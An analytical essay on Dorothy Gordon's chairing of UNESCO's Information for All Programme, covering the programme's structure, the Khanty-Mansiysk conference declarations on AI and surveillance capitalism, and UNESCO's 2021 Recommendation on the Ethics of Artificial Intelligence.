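# Dorothy Gordon's chairing of UNESCO's Information for All Programme and its turn toward AI

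## The programme, its six priorities and the powers of its chair

UNESCO set up the Information for All Programme (IFAP), an intergovernmental programme, in 2001 to help member states make policy on access to information and knowledge. Dorothy Gordon, a Ghanaian technology and development specialist, chaired its governing council from 2018 to 2023. During that time the programme took up artificial intelligence, although none of its six priorities mentions the subject. How far Gordon was responsible for this depends partly on the chair's powers, which are more limited than the title suggests.

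The programme is based on UNESCO's idea of a knowledge society, in which people are not only connected but can find, use and create information. IFAP has the narrower task of helping governments write and carry out national information policies. According to ICEGOV's *UNESCO*, a profile on the site of a conference series about electronic government, its six priorities are information for development, information literacy, information preservation, information ethics, information accessibility and multilingualism.

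Information for development means using information to improve how people live. One such UNESCO project gave digital tools to 58 local radio stations in 10 countries, so that people on low incomes, especially women and girls, could hear about local problems and join the debate on them. UNESCO (2018) described the project in its yearly report to the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Information literacy is the skill of finding, judging and using information. UNESCO runs an annual week on media and information literacy, which took place in Kaunas, Lithuania, and Riga, Latvia, in October 2018. Accessibility concerns whether people can get information and use it. UNESCO's help to more than 20 countries in 2017 and 2018 with policies on open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may copy and adapt, falls under this priority.

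Preservation means keeping records usable while tapes decay and formats change. At the 49th annual conference of IASA, an association of sound and audiovisual archives, Gordon warned that recordings of languages and cultures from the early twentieth century were under threat and promised that IFAP and IASA would work on the problem together, as Seay reported in *UNESCO IFAP Attends IASA at IAS*. Information ethics covers the ethical, legal and social effects of information technologies. In June 2018 IFAP helped to organise a two-day conference in Paris on "safe and ethical cyberspace", where speakers discussed cyber-risk insurance and how platforms use data. On multilingualism, the UNESCO official Indrajit Banerjee said in the Internet Governance Forum's *WS182 Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights and SDGs* (2018) that about 400 of the world's 7,000 languages were available online and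 that he expected 60 to 65% of all languages to disappear by the end of the century.

The radio stations, the literacy week and the teaching materials were projects of UNESCO as a whole. IFAP shares each of its six fields with others, so it is hard to assign credit to the programme or its chair.

### Who decides what

The top body is UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of all member states. It elects the states that make up IFAP's Intergovernmental Council (22 of them in 2020) and can change the Council's statutes. The Council elects a Bureau, made up of a chair, vice-chairs and a rapporteur, to lead its work between sessions. Working groups of experts, each attached to one of the six priorities, do much of the thinking. The secretariat consists of permanent UNESCO staff, who work for the Director-General and not for the chair of IFAP. *Pledging support to those most in need*, India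 Education Diary's account of the Council's March 2020 session, describes much of this structure but does not define the chair's formal powers.

The Bureau matters because the Council seldom meets. The Council's online session in September 2020, held to begin shaping a new strategic plan, was only its 11th since 2001, according to IFACCA's *UNESCO IFAP set to deliberate on challenges in building inclusive knowledge societies* (2020). The Bureau had already reached its 28th meeting by February 2018, according to v_charneau's *The Bureau of the Intergovernmental Council of the Information for All Programme* (2018). With roughly three Bureau meetings for every Council session, a chair has most of her chances to advance her priorities in the Bureau.

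If an expert in the multilingualism group had wanted IFAP to advise governments in early 2020 on AI tools that work badly in small languages, the group could have collected cases and drafted a paper without a vote. It would also have had to fit the subject into the programme, since AI was not one of the six priorities. The two obvious ways were to file the paper under multilingualism or to present AI as an "emerging issue", a label IFAP had already used for the dark net.

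The paper then reaches the Bureau, where the chair can do the most. She can make time for the subject, send the draft back for more work, ask a vice-chair to find out what governments in a region think, and talk about it in every speech she gives. Her colleagues may still prefer something else, and the Bureau only prepares decisions for the Council. The 22 governments on the Council have to agree, and by custom they seek consensus, so one determined objector probably has more influence than under strict majority rule. If they agree, the advice can enter IFAP's plans.

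The chair can ask the secretariat for staff time to do the work, but she cannot order it. A proposal for something larger, such as a formal UNESCO Recommendation, would have to go outside IFAP. For example, in November 2017 the General Conference asked the Director-General to draft the Recommendation on open educational resources and submit it to the Conference two years later. Recommendations do not bind governments, so each state would still decide whether to change anything at home.

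The chair can bring a subject to people's attention and keep it there, but she can't adopt a policy or commit a government to one. Her power over funding also seems limited. In UNESCO's sister programme for media, the International Programme for the Development of Communication (IPDC), the Bureau selects and funds projects, according to India Education Diary's *New members of UNESCO’s IPDC Council and Bureau elected*. UNESCO's account of the IFAP Bureau elected in March 2020 mentions no such power. Moez Chakchouk, then the UNESCO official in charge of communication and information, told that session that IFAP was a "fast-track to achieve policy consensus", and consensus is a fair description of what the programme can produce.

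### Gordon's career and elections

The chair has so little formal authority that the holder's experience and contacts matter a good deal, and Gordon had plenty of both. According to *UNESCO Information for All Programme*, a page from the online education provider SDG Academy, she was born in Nsawam, Ghana, trained as a development economist at the University of Ghana and the Institute of Development Studies in Sussex, and held senior posts with the UN Development Programme in India, Geneva, New York and Zambia.

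Gordon made her name in Ghana as the first head of the Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre of Excellence in ICT, which offered technology training and consulting. She led it for more than a decade, according to ICEGOV's *Dorothy Gordon*. She used the post to bring more women into science and engineering, support Ghanaian start-ups and build partnerships around the cooperation with India, according to World Science Forum's *Ms Dorothy Gordon*. Both sources are speaker biographies, written to present a guest well, so their praise for the centre's standing in Africa is less reliable than their account of what she worked on.

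Gordon argued that African countries should build their own technology industries on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. She sat on the board of the Linux Professional Institute, which certifies skills in the open-source system Linux, and supported open licences for publications and teaching materials. According to her Creative Commons biography, *Dorothy Gordon*, she also joined an expert working group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative. That membership connects her to AI policy outside UNESCO, though the biography does not date it or describe her role in the group.

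By 2019 Gordon was also on the board of UNESCO's Institute for Information Technologies in Education, which covers digital technology in schooling and teacher training. The Yidan Prize's *Dorothy K. Gordon* now lists her as a former member of that board and as head of the prize's judging panel for education development.

IFAP's Russian committee was the main organiser, with a Russian library centre, of a conference in the Siberian city of Khanty-Mansiysk in June 2018. *UNESCO IFAP Conference*, a notice from the international library federation IFLA, gives the dates as 3 to 8 June. The conference fell in Gordon's term as chair of IFAP if she took office that spring.

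Gordon was almost certainly not yet chair at the time of the Siberian conference. Modern Diplomacy's *UNESCO promotes Internet Universality indicators to advance SDGs at WSIS Forum 2018* (2018) named her predecessor, Chafica Haddad, as chair of the programme that March. The same article calls Gordon "the UNESCO IFAP Chair on Information Literacy", which means she was leading the programme's work on one priority, not the programme as a whole. Haddad still appears as "Chair IFAP Council" in the programme, published by Université Paris-Saclay, of the cyberspace ethics conference held on 14 and 15 June, six days after the Siberian conference closed.

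The Council re-elected Oman as a vice-chair at its 10th session, held in Paris on 20 and 21 June, according to an Omani press release carried by Zawya (2018). Gordon was most likely elected at the same session, since the Council was filling Bureau seats and her term began that year. This date is an inference, because neither the press release nor the Oman Observer's report of the vote mentions a new chair. It is much more certain that the early June conference took place under Haddad.

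On 2 March 2020, at an extraordinary session in Paris, the Council unanimously elected Gordon to a second term as chair, covering 2020 and 2021. It chose Belgium, Jamaica, Malaysia and the Russian Federation as vice-chairs and Oman as rapporteur. Cordel Green took Jamaica's seat, and JNC-UNESCO's *New Vice Chair, IFAP* introduced him as the representative of Latin America and the Caribbean. Gordon stayed until 2023, which implies at least one further renewal.

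In November 2019 the General Conference had cut the Bureau she now led from eight members to six, as part of an effort to make governing bodies across UNESCO and the UN more alike. Each of UNESCO's six electoral groups, which are broadly regional, now had one officer. The chair could consult every region by speaking to five people, but she had fewer colleagues to share the work.

"We must focus at the country level", Gordon told the Council, and she asked for policies that would improve the lives of people who needed IFAP's support. She also recalled the programme's commitment to emergent issues. The India Education Diary account contains no remark on AI by her. The call for country-level work fits her career and IFAP's mandate, but it fits less well with how the programme works. IFAP is good at producing agreed texts in Paris but depends on governments for nearly everything after that.

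### The ROAM principles and the forum of November 2018

She had made much the same point two years earlier about UNESCO's internet indicators, which countries could use to examine their own internet policies. UNESCO based the indicators on four principles its member states had agreed on, known as ROAM: the internet should respect human rights, be open, be accessible to all, and be "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, civil society and others take part in its governance alongside governments. At a UN forum in March 2018, Gordon said the indicators could be "really transformational" and asked UNESCO to pay for an online platform where people could share how they had applied and adapted them in each country.

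The final set has 303 indicators, 109 of them core, and adds cross-cutting themes such as gender to the four principles. Haddad had said in March that IFAP would be a place to debate the indicators and put them into practice. But the endorsement came from the Council of IPDC, the media programme, on 21 November 2018. It was only for voluntary use, which is about as much as a UNESCO council can do with such a tool.

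A week earlier, UNESCO staff had applied the same principles to AI at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that UNESCO hosted in Paris from 12 to 14 November. Banerjee and Guy Berger, UNESCO's director for freedom of expression and media development, chaired the session on AI, human rights and development. Berger said UNESCO approached every internet question through ROAM, including online radicalisation, false news and AI. Banerjee wanted the debate on ethics to start early this time, because with earlier technologies it had come "far too late".

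As the panel went on, Berger matched each contribution to a letter of ROAM. He put privacy under rights and open data under openness. Accessibility included language, relevance and media and information literacy, so that one letter covered at least three of IFAP's priorities. By the middle of the session this had become a running joke, and Thomas Hughes, the director of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, asked Berger not to say "ROAM" after his remarks.

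Hughes also asked UNESCO to test whether the principles covered AI. He said that ethical frameworks for AI had to be enforceable and comply with the rule of law, and that company secrecy made harm from AI systems hard to study. Sorting a topic under a heading does not meet any of these concerns. For example, a government that classifies facial recognition under "rights" still has to decide whether the police may use it.

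ROAM includes both openness and accessibility, but it also gives a government with a small budget no way to choose between them. Two other speakers exposed this gap, apparently without meaning to. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher from Slovenia, argued that AI was within reach of poor countries because the important software was free and much of the data was available. Berger welcomed this as a case of openness. Yet Nnenna Nwakanma of the World Wide Web Foundation had just pointed out that half the world was offline, and that a gigabyte of data might cost someone in Sudan 15 to 20% of a month's income, so free software would do little for people who could not afford to download it.

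Others at UNESCO besides Berger and Banerjee were working on AI. The organisation's commission on the ethics of science and technology was drafting a report on the subject. UNESCO also held an open discussion in Paris the day after the forum closed, and a conference in Morocco that December on AI in Africa. Gordon was not among the speakers Berger introduced. She had probably been chair of IFAP for less than five months at the time.

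## Gordon's Montréal talk and the Khanty-Mansiysk conference documents, 2018 to 2021

Gordon gave her view of AI in Montréal on 28 May 2019, about a year into her term. Jean Lebel, the president of Canada's International Development Research Centre, had invited her, and CORIM, a Montréal forum on international affairs, hosted the talk. She saw opportunities for the Global South in AI. But according to CORIM's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Development* (2019), she said a big problem with new technology was decision-makers with "no ability to judge" whether the products being sold to them would work.

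The argument is roughly that AI could do a good deal of good in poor countries, depending on which products their governments choose. Officials who cannot check a seller's claims have to choose on trust, so some of what they buy will fail, and the country will lose both the money and the benefit. Gordon based the warning on how developing countries had adopted earlier technologies, according to AI4D's *UNESCO’s Dorothy Gordon* (2019). The point about waste is an inference, since the written summaries of the talk are brief.

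The comparison with earlier technologies may understate the problem. A water pump that works in a demonstration will probably work in a village, at least for a while, but an AI system can do well on the seller's data and badly on a new country's. Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose software for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays catches 90% of the people who have the disease and clears 90% of those who don't. If a health ministry uses it to screen 10,000 people, 1% of whom have tuberculosis, it will find 90 of the 100 sick people but also flag 990 healthy ones. Eleven in every twelve people sent for further tests will be healthy. The software may still be worth the price if those tests are cheap, but a minister who doesn't know to ask about false positives can't judge whether it is.

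The topics CORIM listed for the talk are the main evidence of what Gordon wanted from governments. She discussed the skills, data and regulation available in several African countries, and whether the continent's own innovation economy could meet its demand for "human-centred" AI. These topics suggest she wanted governments to train people who can test a product, collect local data to test it on, and support local firms that could build an alternative. This resembles her earlier argument for local industries based on open-source software. But open code helps a buyer less with AI than with ordinary software. The ministry could learn little from the X-ray program's code about how many healthy people it will flag, so somebody would still have to run the trial. Few small countries can afford a team for that in every ministry, which is presumably one reason she also called for international collaboration.

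Gordon also discussed AI and development in Africa in a French-language interview with Radio-Canada. Two years later she was due to speak in Khanty-Mansiysk at the third conference in an IFAP series that had begun there in June 2018. The first two conferences had produced agreed texts on digital technology, which dealt with AI rather differently.

### The Ugra Declaration of 2018

Khanty-Mansiysk is the capital of Ugra, an oil region that had a cooperation agreement with UNESCO and paid for the 2018 conference, according to IFLA's notice. The city had already hosted an expert meeting on online multilingualism in June 2017. The participants' final text, UNESCO's *Ugra Declaration 2017* (2017), described the meeting as a contribution by Russia and the region to IFAP.

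About 100 people from 40 countries came to the Khanty-Mansiysk conference in June 2018, when Haddad was still chair of IFAP. They included academics, librarians, officials and people from the media and technology industries. The organisers were the regional government, Russia's national commission for UNESCO, UNESCO with IFAP, UNESCO's Moscow-based institute for technology in education, Russia's IFAP committee and the Interregional Library Cooperation Centre. At the end, the participants adopted the Ugra Declaration. Its full text is in UNESCO's *Tangible and Intangible Impact of Information and Communication in the Digital Age* (2021), the draft programme of the third conference.

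The last two organisers in practice operated as one. The library centre, a Moscow non-governmental organisation, does the committee's work, and Evgeny Kuzmin headed both by 2021. The committee is not independent of the state, because it comes under the national commission and the Ministry of Culture, and its members include government agencies.

The organisers had also written much of the Declaration before anyone arrived. IFLA's advance notice lists six social problems, including information overload, "post-truth" politics and the replacement of older cultural rules by automated "social algorithms". The Declaration repeats all six, often in the same words, and adds three more: the power of digital platforms, the erosion of privacy by companies and governments, and AI technologies "tending to shape humanity's access to information". The notice had mentioned AI only in a list of new technologies,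 so the point about AI closest to IFAP's purpose seems to have entered the text late, and it got a single line. The Declaration credits representatives of 36 countries, including Ghana, with the drafting but does not name them.

Most of the recommendations concern digital technology in general. The participants asked UNESCO's member states, UN agencies and others to agree on a global report about the social and cultural changes that digital technology brings, and to support an interdisciplinary group that would try to foresee the effects of new technologies. They wanted limits on the use of personal data, with protection against governments as well as companies. They also asked governments and research institutions to prioritize open science. Because the request for a global report went to so many bodies, none in particular had to produce it, and a year later the region's governor, Natalia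 Komarova, was still describing it as a proposal.

One recommendation is relevant to Gordon's later complaint. The participants wanted people who design algorithms for personal data to follow the ethical codes of the IEEE and the ACM, professional bodies for engineers and computer scientists. The ACM's principles include validation and testing, so a company that followed them would have some evidence to show the ministry considering the X-ray software. But the recommendation is aimed at developers, and the Declaration contains no advice for a buyer whose supplier ignores the codes.

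### Malicious use of AI in the 2019 Resolution

The second conference opened on 9 June 2019, twelve days after Gordon's talk in Montréal. It again drew about 100 people, this time from 33 countries. Russia's IFAP committee, the library centre and UNESCO's education institute organised it. UNESCO and IFAP, previously listed as organisers, were now listed as supporters, along with the regional government and Russia's UNESCO commission.

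AI now had its own panel and took up much more of the final text, the Ugra Resolution. The participants warned that people could lose their privacy and autonomy, and that uncontrolled use of data could lead to profiling and exclusion, creating "another digital divide". They noted that American and Chinese platforms dominated the world market. They asked governments and international bodies to fund research on the social effects of AI alongside investment in the technology, and to study how to regulate digital platforms, covering data, transparency, tax evasion and "psychological warfare". They also wanted research on alternatives to an internet economy that trades in personal information.

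In the strongest passage, the participants said malicious use of AI deserved special attention because of its "possible global catastrophic effects", but in the same sentence they asked for a realistic view of what AI was and could do at the time. Their examples were deepfakes, "fake people", software that reads or imitates emotion, and predictive analytics. They wrote that such tools, if used maliciously, could destabilise countries and the relations between them.

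This claim is about people using AI to manipulate other people, not about a system that escapes human control. The drafters also did not explain how destabilisation would lead to catastrophe. A convincing fake recording of a president ordering an attack could, for example, start a crisis between nuclear powers, but most deepfakes would do far less than that. A government can't do much with the warning without some account of which uses are dangerous.

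The call for realism may reflect a difference among the panel's speakers. Evgeny Pashentsev, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said that human-level AI was still in the future and that people were already using existing AI to manipulate the public. Aleksandr Raikov of the Russian Academy of Sciences discussed a future superintelligence that might do irreparable damage while it was being created. He thought the field needed, among other things, a resolution of the contradictions between quantum mechanics and relativity. The sentence calling for a realistic view of current AI also mentions global catastrophe, so it is compatible with both speakers' views.

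The panel's other subject was "international psychological security". Darya Bazarkina, one of the speakers, and Mark Smirnov explained the term in ALAI's *Artificial intelligence and international psychological security* (2019) as protecting the system of international relations from "negative information and psychological influences", including deliberate attempts by states or other groups to destabilise it for their own advantage. In her talk, Bazarkina said she expected terrorist groups to use AI for both physical attacks and propaganda, because they had already started using social media, encryption and drones once these were on general sale.

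The word "negative" is the weak point in the definition. Anyone would call a forged video of a massacre a negative influence, but a true report of a massacre may also destabilise relations between states, and the government responsible will call it negative too. Because the definition protects the international system and has no test of whether the information is true, it gives no reason to treat the two differently. UNESCO's ROAM principles, which the Resolution also invokes, start from human rights and would protect the true report. The drafters did not say which should take precedence. By 2021 the organisers had at least acknowledged the difficulty by putting the balance between freedom of expression and "information and psychological security" on the agenda.

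The idea had institutional backing in Russia. Two days after the conference closed, the Diplomatic Academy held a seminar on the same theme, with its own final document. Pashentsev also coordinated a European-Russian network of communication researchers that gave the conference academic support, and at least three of the panel's speakers belonged to it. The Resolution's request for an international network of research centres on malicious AI would have benefited them. These connections make the panel a much more likely source for the passage than the chair of IFAP, but they don't prove that the Foreign Ministry wrote it. The panel also had speakers from Morocco, Belgium and Britain, and researchers with no connection to Russia had been worrying about the same tools.

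### Literacy and small languages

Two of IFAP's older priorities, literacy and multilingualism, also appear in both texts. In 2018 the participants asked for educational programmes on the ethical, legal and social aspects of digital life, with special attention to young people, and treated media and information literacy as the main means of providing this education. In 2019 they again recommended media and information literacy, for all levels of education, including lifelong learning. They added that technical training should include more of the humanities, so that the people who build new systems would consider the consequences.

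Gordon was leading IFAP's work on literacy by March 2018 and chaired its working group on media and information literacy in 2021. The problem she described in Montréal is arguably also a lack of literacy, but among ministers and procurement officers. A school course on fake news would not help them much with the tuberculosis software. The phrase "lifelong learning" could cover a course for officials, but nobody at Khanty-Mansiysk spelled that out. A government could therefore carry out the literacy recommendation in full and keep buying products that don't work.

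The 2018 participants wanted open access to research and teaching materials in more languages. In 2019 a section of the conference dealt with technology and linguistic diversity, but it produced no recommendation on languages. Neither year's text connects languages with AI, although developers train language software on large amounts of text and most of the world's languages have little text online.

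The speakers on the 2021 programme had got further. Vicent Climent-Ferrando, of a UNESCO chair on language policy in Barcelona, was to ask whether AI was an opportunity or a threat for minority languages. Three researchers from Tatarstan planned to present work on making Tatar usable in digital systems, and Claudio Menezes of the University of Brasilia had a paper on analysing an indigenous Brazilian language with a standard software toolkit. Kuzmin chaired IFAP's multilingualism group, so he had more to do with this part of IFAP's work on AI than Gordon did.

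### Surveillance capitalism in 2021

The third conference took place on 17 and 18 June 2021, partly online. More than 150 experts from 58 countries took part, according to Eurispes, an Italian research institute that sent a representative. The organisers promised more attention to the social and philosophical effects of AI, and put "surveillance capitalism", a term popularised by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, first on the agenda.

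Participants gave their account of it in a third final document, the Ugra Memorandum. Platforms began by solving particular problems, such as exchanging information or selling goods, then grew into monopolies and later into "ecosystems" that took over parts of ordinary business and even government services. They constantly collect personal data, often without consent, and use it to make money and to steer what people think and do. The participants also blamed these companies for "filter bubbles", where people see mostly what they already agree with.

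Their main proposal was a Universal Digital Code of Ethics, which would set limits on digital change and serve as a basis for regulation. They also wanted school courses on the good and bad sides of digital technology, a role for civil society in governing it, and constant monitoring of its social effects with the help of independent public authorities. The monitoring seems the most useful of these, because an independent authority could investigate a particular system and publish what it found. A universal code would need agreement among governments that disagree about surveillance.

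The criticism covered governments as well as Western companies, and it did not come only from Russians. The 2018 participants had already objected to government surveillance, and Eurispes describes surveillance capitalism as the joint work of big companies and public administrations. The programme also ranged widely. One Russian speaker's title asked whether the "Great Reset", a slogan for economic recovery after the pandemic, was an "open conspiracy" to seize world power.

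The draft programme in UNESCO's booklet makes it fairly clear that Kuzmin ran the event. He shared the chair of the organising committee with the region's deputy governor, and he alone chaired the programme committee and the conference's working group. He was also scheduled to moderate the opening, present three papers and speak at the close. Gordon was one of 15 ordinary members of the organising committee and sat on neither of the other bodies. She was scheduled to give a greeting at the opening and speak at the close, but not to present a paper. Kuzmin was by then a vice-chair of IFAP's Council, and so Gordon's colleague in the Bureau, which meant Russia's committee could present its conference as IFAP business with some justification.

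Eurispes names Gordon and Kuzmin as the promoters of the conference and attributes to them a joint message issued when the participants approved the Memorandum. In the institute's paraphrase, they said that the digital revolution should be judged by its effects on society and culture as well as its economic gains, and that scientists had a particular ethical responsibility. The message shows that Gordon publicly supported the event, but not that she wrote any of the Memorandum or which parts of the message were hers. Eurispes also overstates the text's authority by calling it "Unesco's 'Ugra Memorandum'", since a final document of this kind commits only the people who agreed to it.

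Gordon's concerns partly overlap with those raised at the conferences. She favoured local industries, and the 2019 participants disliked the dominance of foreign platforms. The Yidan Prize calls her a strong advocate of the ROAM principles, which appear in the 2019 Resolution. But ROAM was a common term at UNESCO. An unnamed person from Ghana helped draft both the Resolution and the Declaration. That person could have been Gordon, but there is no good reason to credit her with either text.

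In Montréal, Gordon worried about technology that fails to do what the seller promised, while the drafters at Khanty-Mansiysk worried mostly about technology that works too well in the hands of propagandists or advertising companies. A government might face both dangers at once, but it would need different people to deal with them. It would need engineers and statisticians in its purchasing department for the first, and regulators for the second. If one accepts the idea of psychological security, the second would also require diplomats and security services.

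### The series after February 2022

The conferences continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Participants adopted an Ugra Communiqué in 2022, while Gordon was chair of IFAP, and an Ugra Statement in 2023, the year she left. The sixth conference, in June 2024, drew about 150 experts. People from 41 countries, including Ghana, France and Canada, helped write its final document.

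UNESCO's place in the series had changed by then. The *Ugra Declaration 2024* (Commission of the Russian Federation for UNESCO, 2024) lists neither UNESCO nor its education institute among the organisers or supporters. The organisers were Russia's IFAP committee, the library centre and the regional government, with support from Russia's UNESCO commission and its delegation to UNESCO. They described the event as part of implementing IFAP "in Russia", while the earlier texts referred only to IFAP. The document doesn't explain the change, but the war is the most likely reason.

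AI had one line in the 2018 list of problems but was the main subject in 2024. The participants recommended standards for AI literacy and suggested training AI on texts in indigenous languages, applying two of IFAP's old priorities to the new technology. They also observed that only a few countries could afford to develop advanced systems. Most of the others will buy them, as Gordon had assumed in Montréal five years earlier.

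## The information ethics group and UNESCO's AI Recommendation

In November 2021, near the end of Gordon's second term, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Like the Khanty-Mansiysk documents, it does not bind governments, but it has far more authority because it comes from the General Conference, UNESCO's highest body. IFAP's working group on information ethics says it contributed to the Recommendation.

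The group's chair was Yves Poullet, an emeritus professor at the University of Namur in Belgium and a member of the litigation chamber of the Belgian data protection authority. UNESCO's web page for the group, *Information Ethics Working Group (IEWG)*, lists 15 members from 11 countries. Most are academics, including Christoph Lütge, who directs an institute for AI ethics in Munich, and Coetzee Bester, who directs a centre for information ethics in Pretoria. The list does not include Gordon, but it does include two of her colleagues in the Bureau, Cordel Green of Jamaica and Poullet, who was a vice-chair of IFAP by August 2021.

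The group starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its members see ethics as a way of deciding which direction technology should take, and so what kind of society people want to live in. For example, a court can decide whether the police broke the law by using facial recognition to scan a crowd, but there may not yet be a legal answer to the wider question of whether anyone should build a city where cameras recognise every passer-by.

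The group chose to study technologies including facial recognition, care robots, self-driving cars and genetic manipulation. It also took up disinformation, education, the environment and the effects of digital technology on indigenous communities. Poullet and his vice-chair, Noémi Bontridder, published an article on AI and disinformation in 2021. In January of that year, Stefaan Verhulst of New York University wrote about unequal access to data, which matters to the kind of buyer Gordon had described in Montréal. A health ministry with no usable collection of chest X-rays, for example, cannot run some of the tests on tuberculosis software that a company with a million of them can.

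### How UNESCO made the Recommendation

COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, produced a preliminary study in 2019. That November, the General Conference asked the Director-General to have a text ready within two years. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first version in about six weeks.

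UNESCO collected comments on the text from June to August. It received more than 800 responses to the public online consultation, while over 500 people joined regional meetings and about 500 more attended workshops run by partner organisations. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), these consultations produced more than 50,000 comments. The 24 experts finished revising the text in early September.

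Governments then took over the text. Forty-eight member states sent written comments, and about 300 participants, representing 102 states and 49 observers, negotiated online in April and June 2021. The April session covered only a small part of the text. Delegates therefore spent more than 40 hours over 12 days between the two sessions on over 300 amendments, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on 23 November.

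This process ran outside IFAP. The staff who supported the experts came from UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, whereas IFAP comes under communication and information. In a 2019 session transcribed by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a UNESCO speaker had already presented IFAP's action line on information ethics as separate from COMEST's work on AI with the secretariat. In June 2021 delegates cut most lists of organisations from the text but kept the names of UNESCO bodies with a specific mandate in ethics, which included COMEST and two bioethics committees but not IFAP.

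The ethics group claims on its page that it "has brought its expertise to this global standard setting document", but does not explain whether members sent comments, advised a delegation or spoke to the drafters. The rapporteur's report on the negotiations mentions neither the group nor IFAP. Poullet did not claim a drafting role when he presented the text in Nairobi in August 2021. In his slides, *Beyond AI Ethics UNESCO Recommendations* (Poullet, 2021), he credited the expert group and the governments, and he took his summary of how law relates to ethics almost word for word from the rapporteur.

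The group may well have commented during the consultation, where one response among 800 would be hard to trace. But no other record confirms the contribution, and the claim is too vague to show that IFAP changed any provision. It is even weaker evidence about Gordon, because the page does not mention her.

### Access to information, literacy and languages

The experts' 2020 drafts referred to "barriers of rights to information". Some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration, and delegates agreed to stop using the word "right" for access to information, though they kept it for privacy. The published preamble (UNESCO, 2021) refers to "barriers to access to information". This was a loss for a programme built around such access, because a person can claim a right against somebody, while better access is only something governments ought to work towards.

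Delegates did agree that states should use AI to improve access to information for researchers, journalists and the public, and should publish more official data. They also agreed that states should make sure users of online platforms can find a range of viewpoints, learn why a platform has removed their content, and appeal the removal. Iran wanted to delete a reference to UNESCO's internet indicators, but the other governments refused.

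The Recommendation's literacy provisions cover much of what IFAP had promoted for years. Under these provisions, states should offer AI literacy education to the public at all levels and teach the skills people need first, including reading, numeracy, coding, and media and information literacy. People should also learn how recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user, can help or harm them.

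Other provisions come closer to Gordon's worry about officials who cannot judge what they are buying. Under the policy chapters, public authorities should first assess whether AI is appropriate, and AI systems for health should be safe, effective and "scientifically and medically proven". A ministry that followed this advice would ask for a proper trial of the tuberculosis software before paying for it.

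UNESCO was to help states with two tools, one to assess how ready a country is for AI and another to assess the ethical effects of a particular system. Russia objected that the text put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Other delegations replied that the offer was only for "interested" states.

The Recommendation warns that automated translation and voice assistants may reduce the use of endangered languages and dialects, and so contribute to their disappearance. For example, someone whose phone recognizes spoken English but not Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, has one more reason to speak English. Under the Recommendation, states should study such effects and consider using AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages.

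Delegates disagreed over the language of courses on AI ethics. They settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages" because they considered minority languages already covered by "local". Russia put on record its concern that speakers of minority languages might lose out. That concern fits the attention its IFAP committee had long given to multilingualism, although the rapporteur does not connect the two.

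### Can principles work without law?

Poullet spoke in Nairobi at a training workshop on public access to information in eastern Africa. One of his slides describes the Recommendation as "Non binding instrument BUT", then mentions the call for governments to put its provisions into effect. He thought the document "very complete and courageous". He also counted more than 60 texts on AI by international public and private bodies, and called AI ethics a buzzword.

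Suppose a health ministry buys tuberculosis-detection software without a trial, and the software misses hundreds of sick people. The ministry has ignored UNESCO's AI Recommendation, but a patient can't sue over that and UNESCO can't impose a fine. Unless the country has its own law on medical devices or public purchasing, the minister faces embarrassment at worst.

Some critics believe that ethical principles can cause harm as well as doing too little good. *Why we need to move beyond ethics for governance of AI*, a session proposal for the 2019 Internet Governance Forum (IGF), argues that talk of ethics waters down hard regulation. It also argues that as rules tighten in rich countries, companies will test new systems in poorer ones, where trials are cheap, populations are diverse and ethical frameworks are limited. Its main example is India's national AI strategy, which presents the country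 as a test bed.

This argument came two years before the Recommendation, and the drafters partly addressed it. Under the Recommendation, developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should respect those standards when they export to countries without them. But this provision is also voluntary, so a company willing to exploit weak rules abroad could ignore it.

Governments also worried that ethics might displace law. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) argued that ethical principles could guide states where the law was unclear or too slow. In 2021 some delegations feared that readers would take this to mean human rights law was no longer fit for purpose. The experts' chair assured them that nobody intended to replace the law, but the delegations insisted that human rights law come first, with ethics as guidance. Poullet repeated this order in Nairobi.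 Putting the law first makes it harder for a government to use an ethics code as an excuse for breaking human rights law, but it doesn't create rules where none exist. For example, human rights treaties don't specify how many healthy people a screening program may wrongly flag.

The best argument for a non-binding text is that governments accepted stronger wording because it could not be enforced against them. In the negotiations, Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, and a large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was not binding. Once delegates had accepted Russia's request to add that states would apply the text "on a voluntary basis", they used the same reasoning against weakening the language on companies. The text rules out AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, and it is hard to imagine all of UNESCO's members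 agreeing to that in a treaty that a court could enforce.

Governments took the Recommendation's wording seriously, even though it was somewhat easier to agree to because nobody has to keep its promises. Russia repeatedly asked the rapporteur to record its reservations, on matters from whistle-blowers to gender diversity, and Singapore worried about a line under which companies might have to share code or data. Diplomats sometimes fight over wording out of habit, but more likely they expected courts, campaigners or their own parliaments to quote the text later.

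Speed and reach also count in the Recommendation's favour. UNESCO went from mandate to adoption in two years, and 193 countries adopted the text, according to Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of it. The European Union proposed a binding AI law in April 2021 and had still not adopted it in October 2023. By then, Ramos said, UNESCO was working with 50 governments on the readiness assessment. The EU's law would reach far fewer countries, but it would be enforceable. The Recommendation seems useful as a starting point for national laws, but of little use to people in a country that doesn't go on to pass them.

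### Brussels, Hyderabad and Kyoto

In Nairobi, Poullet set his group four objectives for the finished Recommendation: to write a comprehensive commentary, hold conferences with local partners, set up regional forums to debate what each provision meant in practice, and produce videos. Its most visible progress was on the conferences. It also offered free online lectures with two partner organisations, including a series on implementing the Recommendation. The commentary is not among the publications on the group's page.

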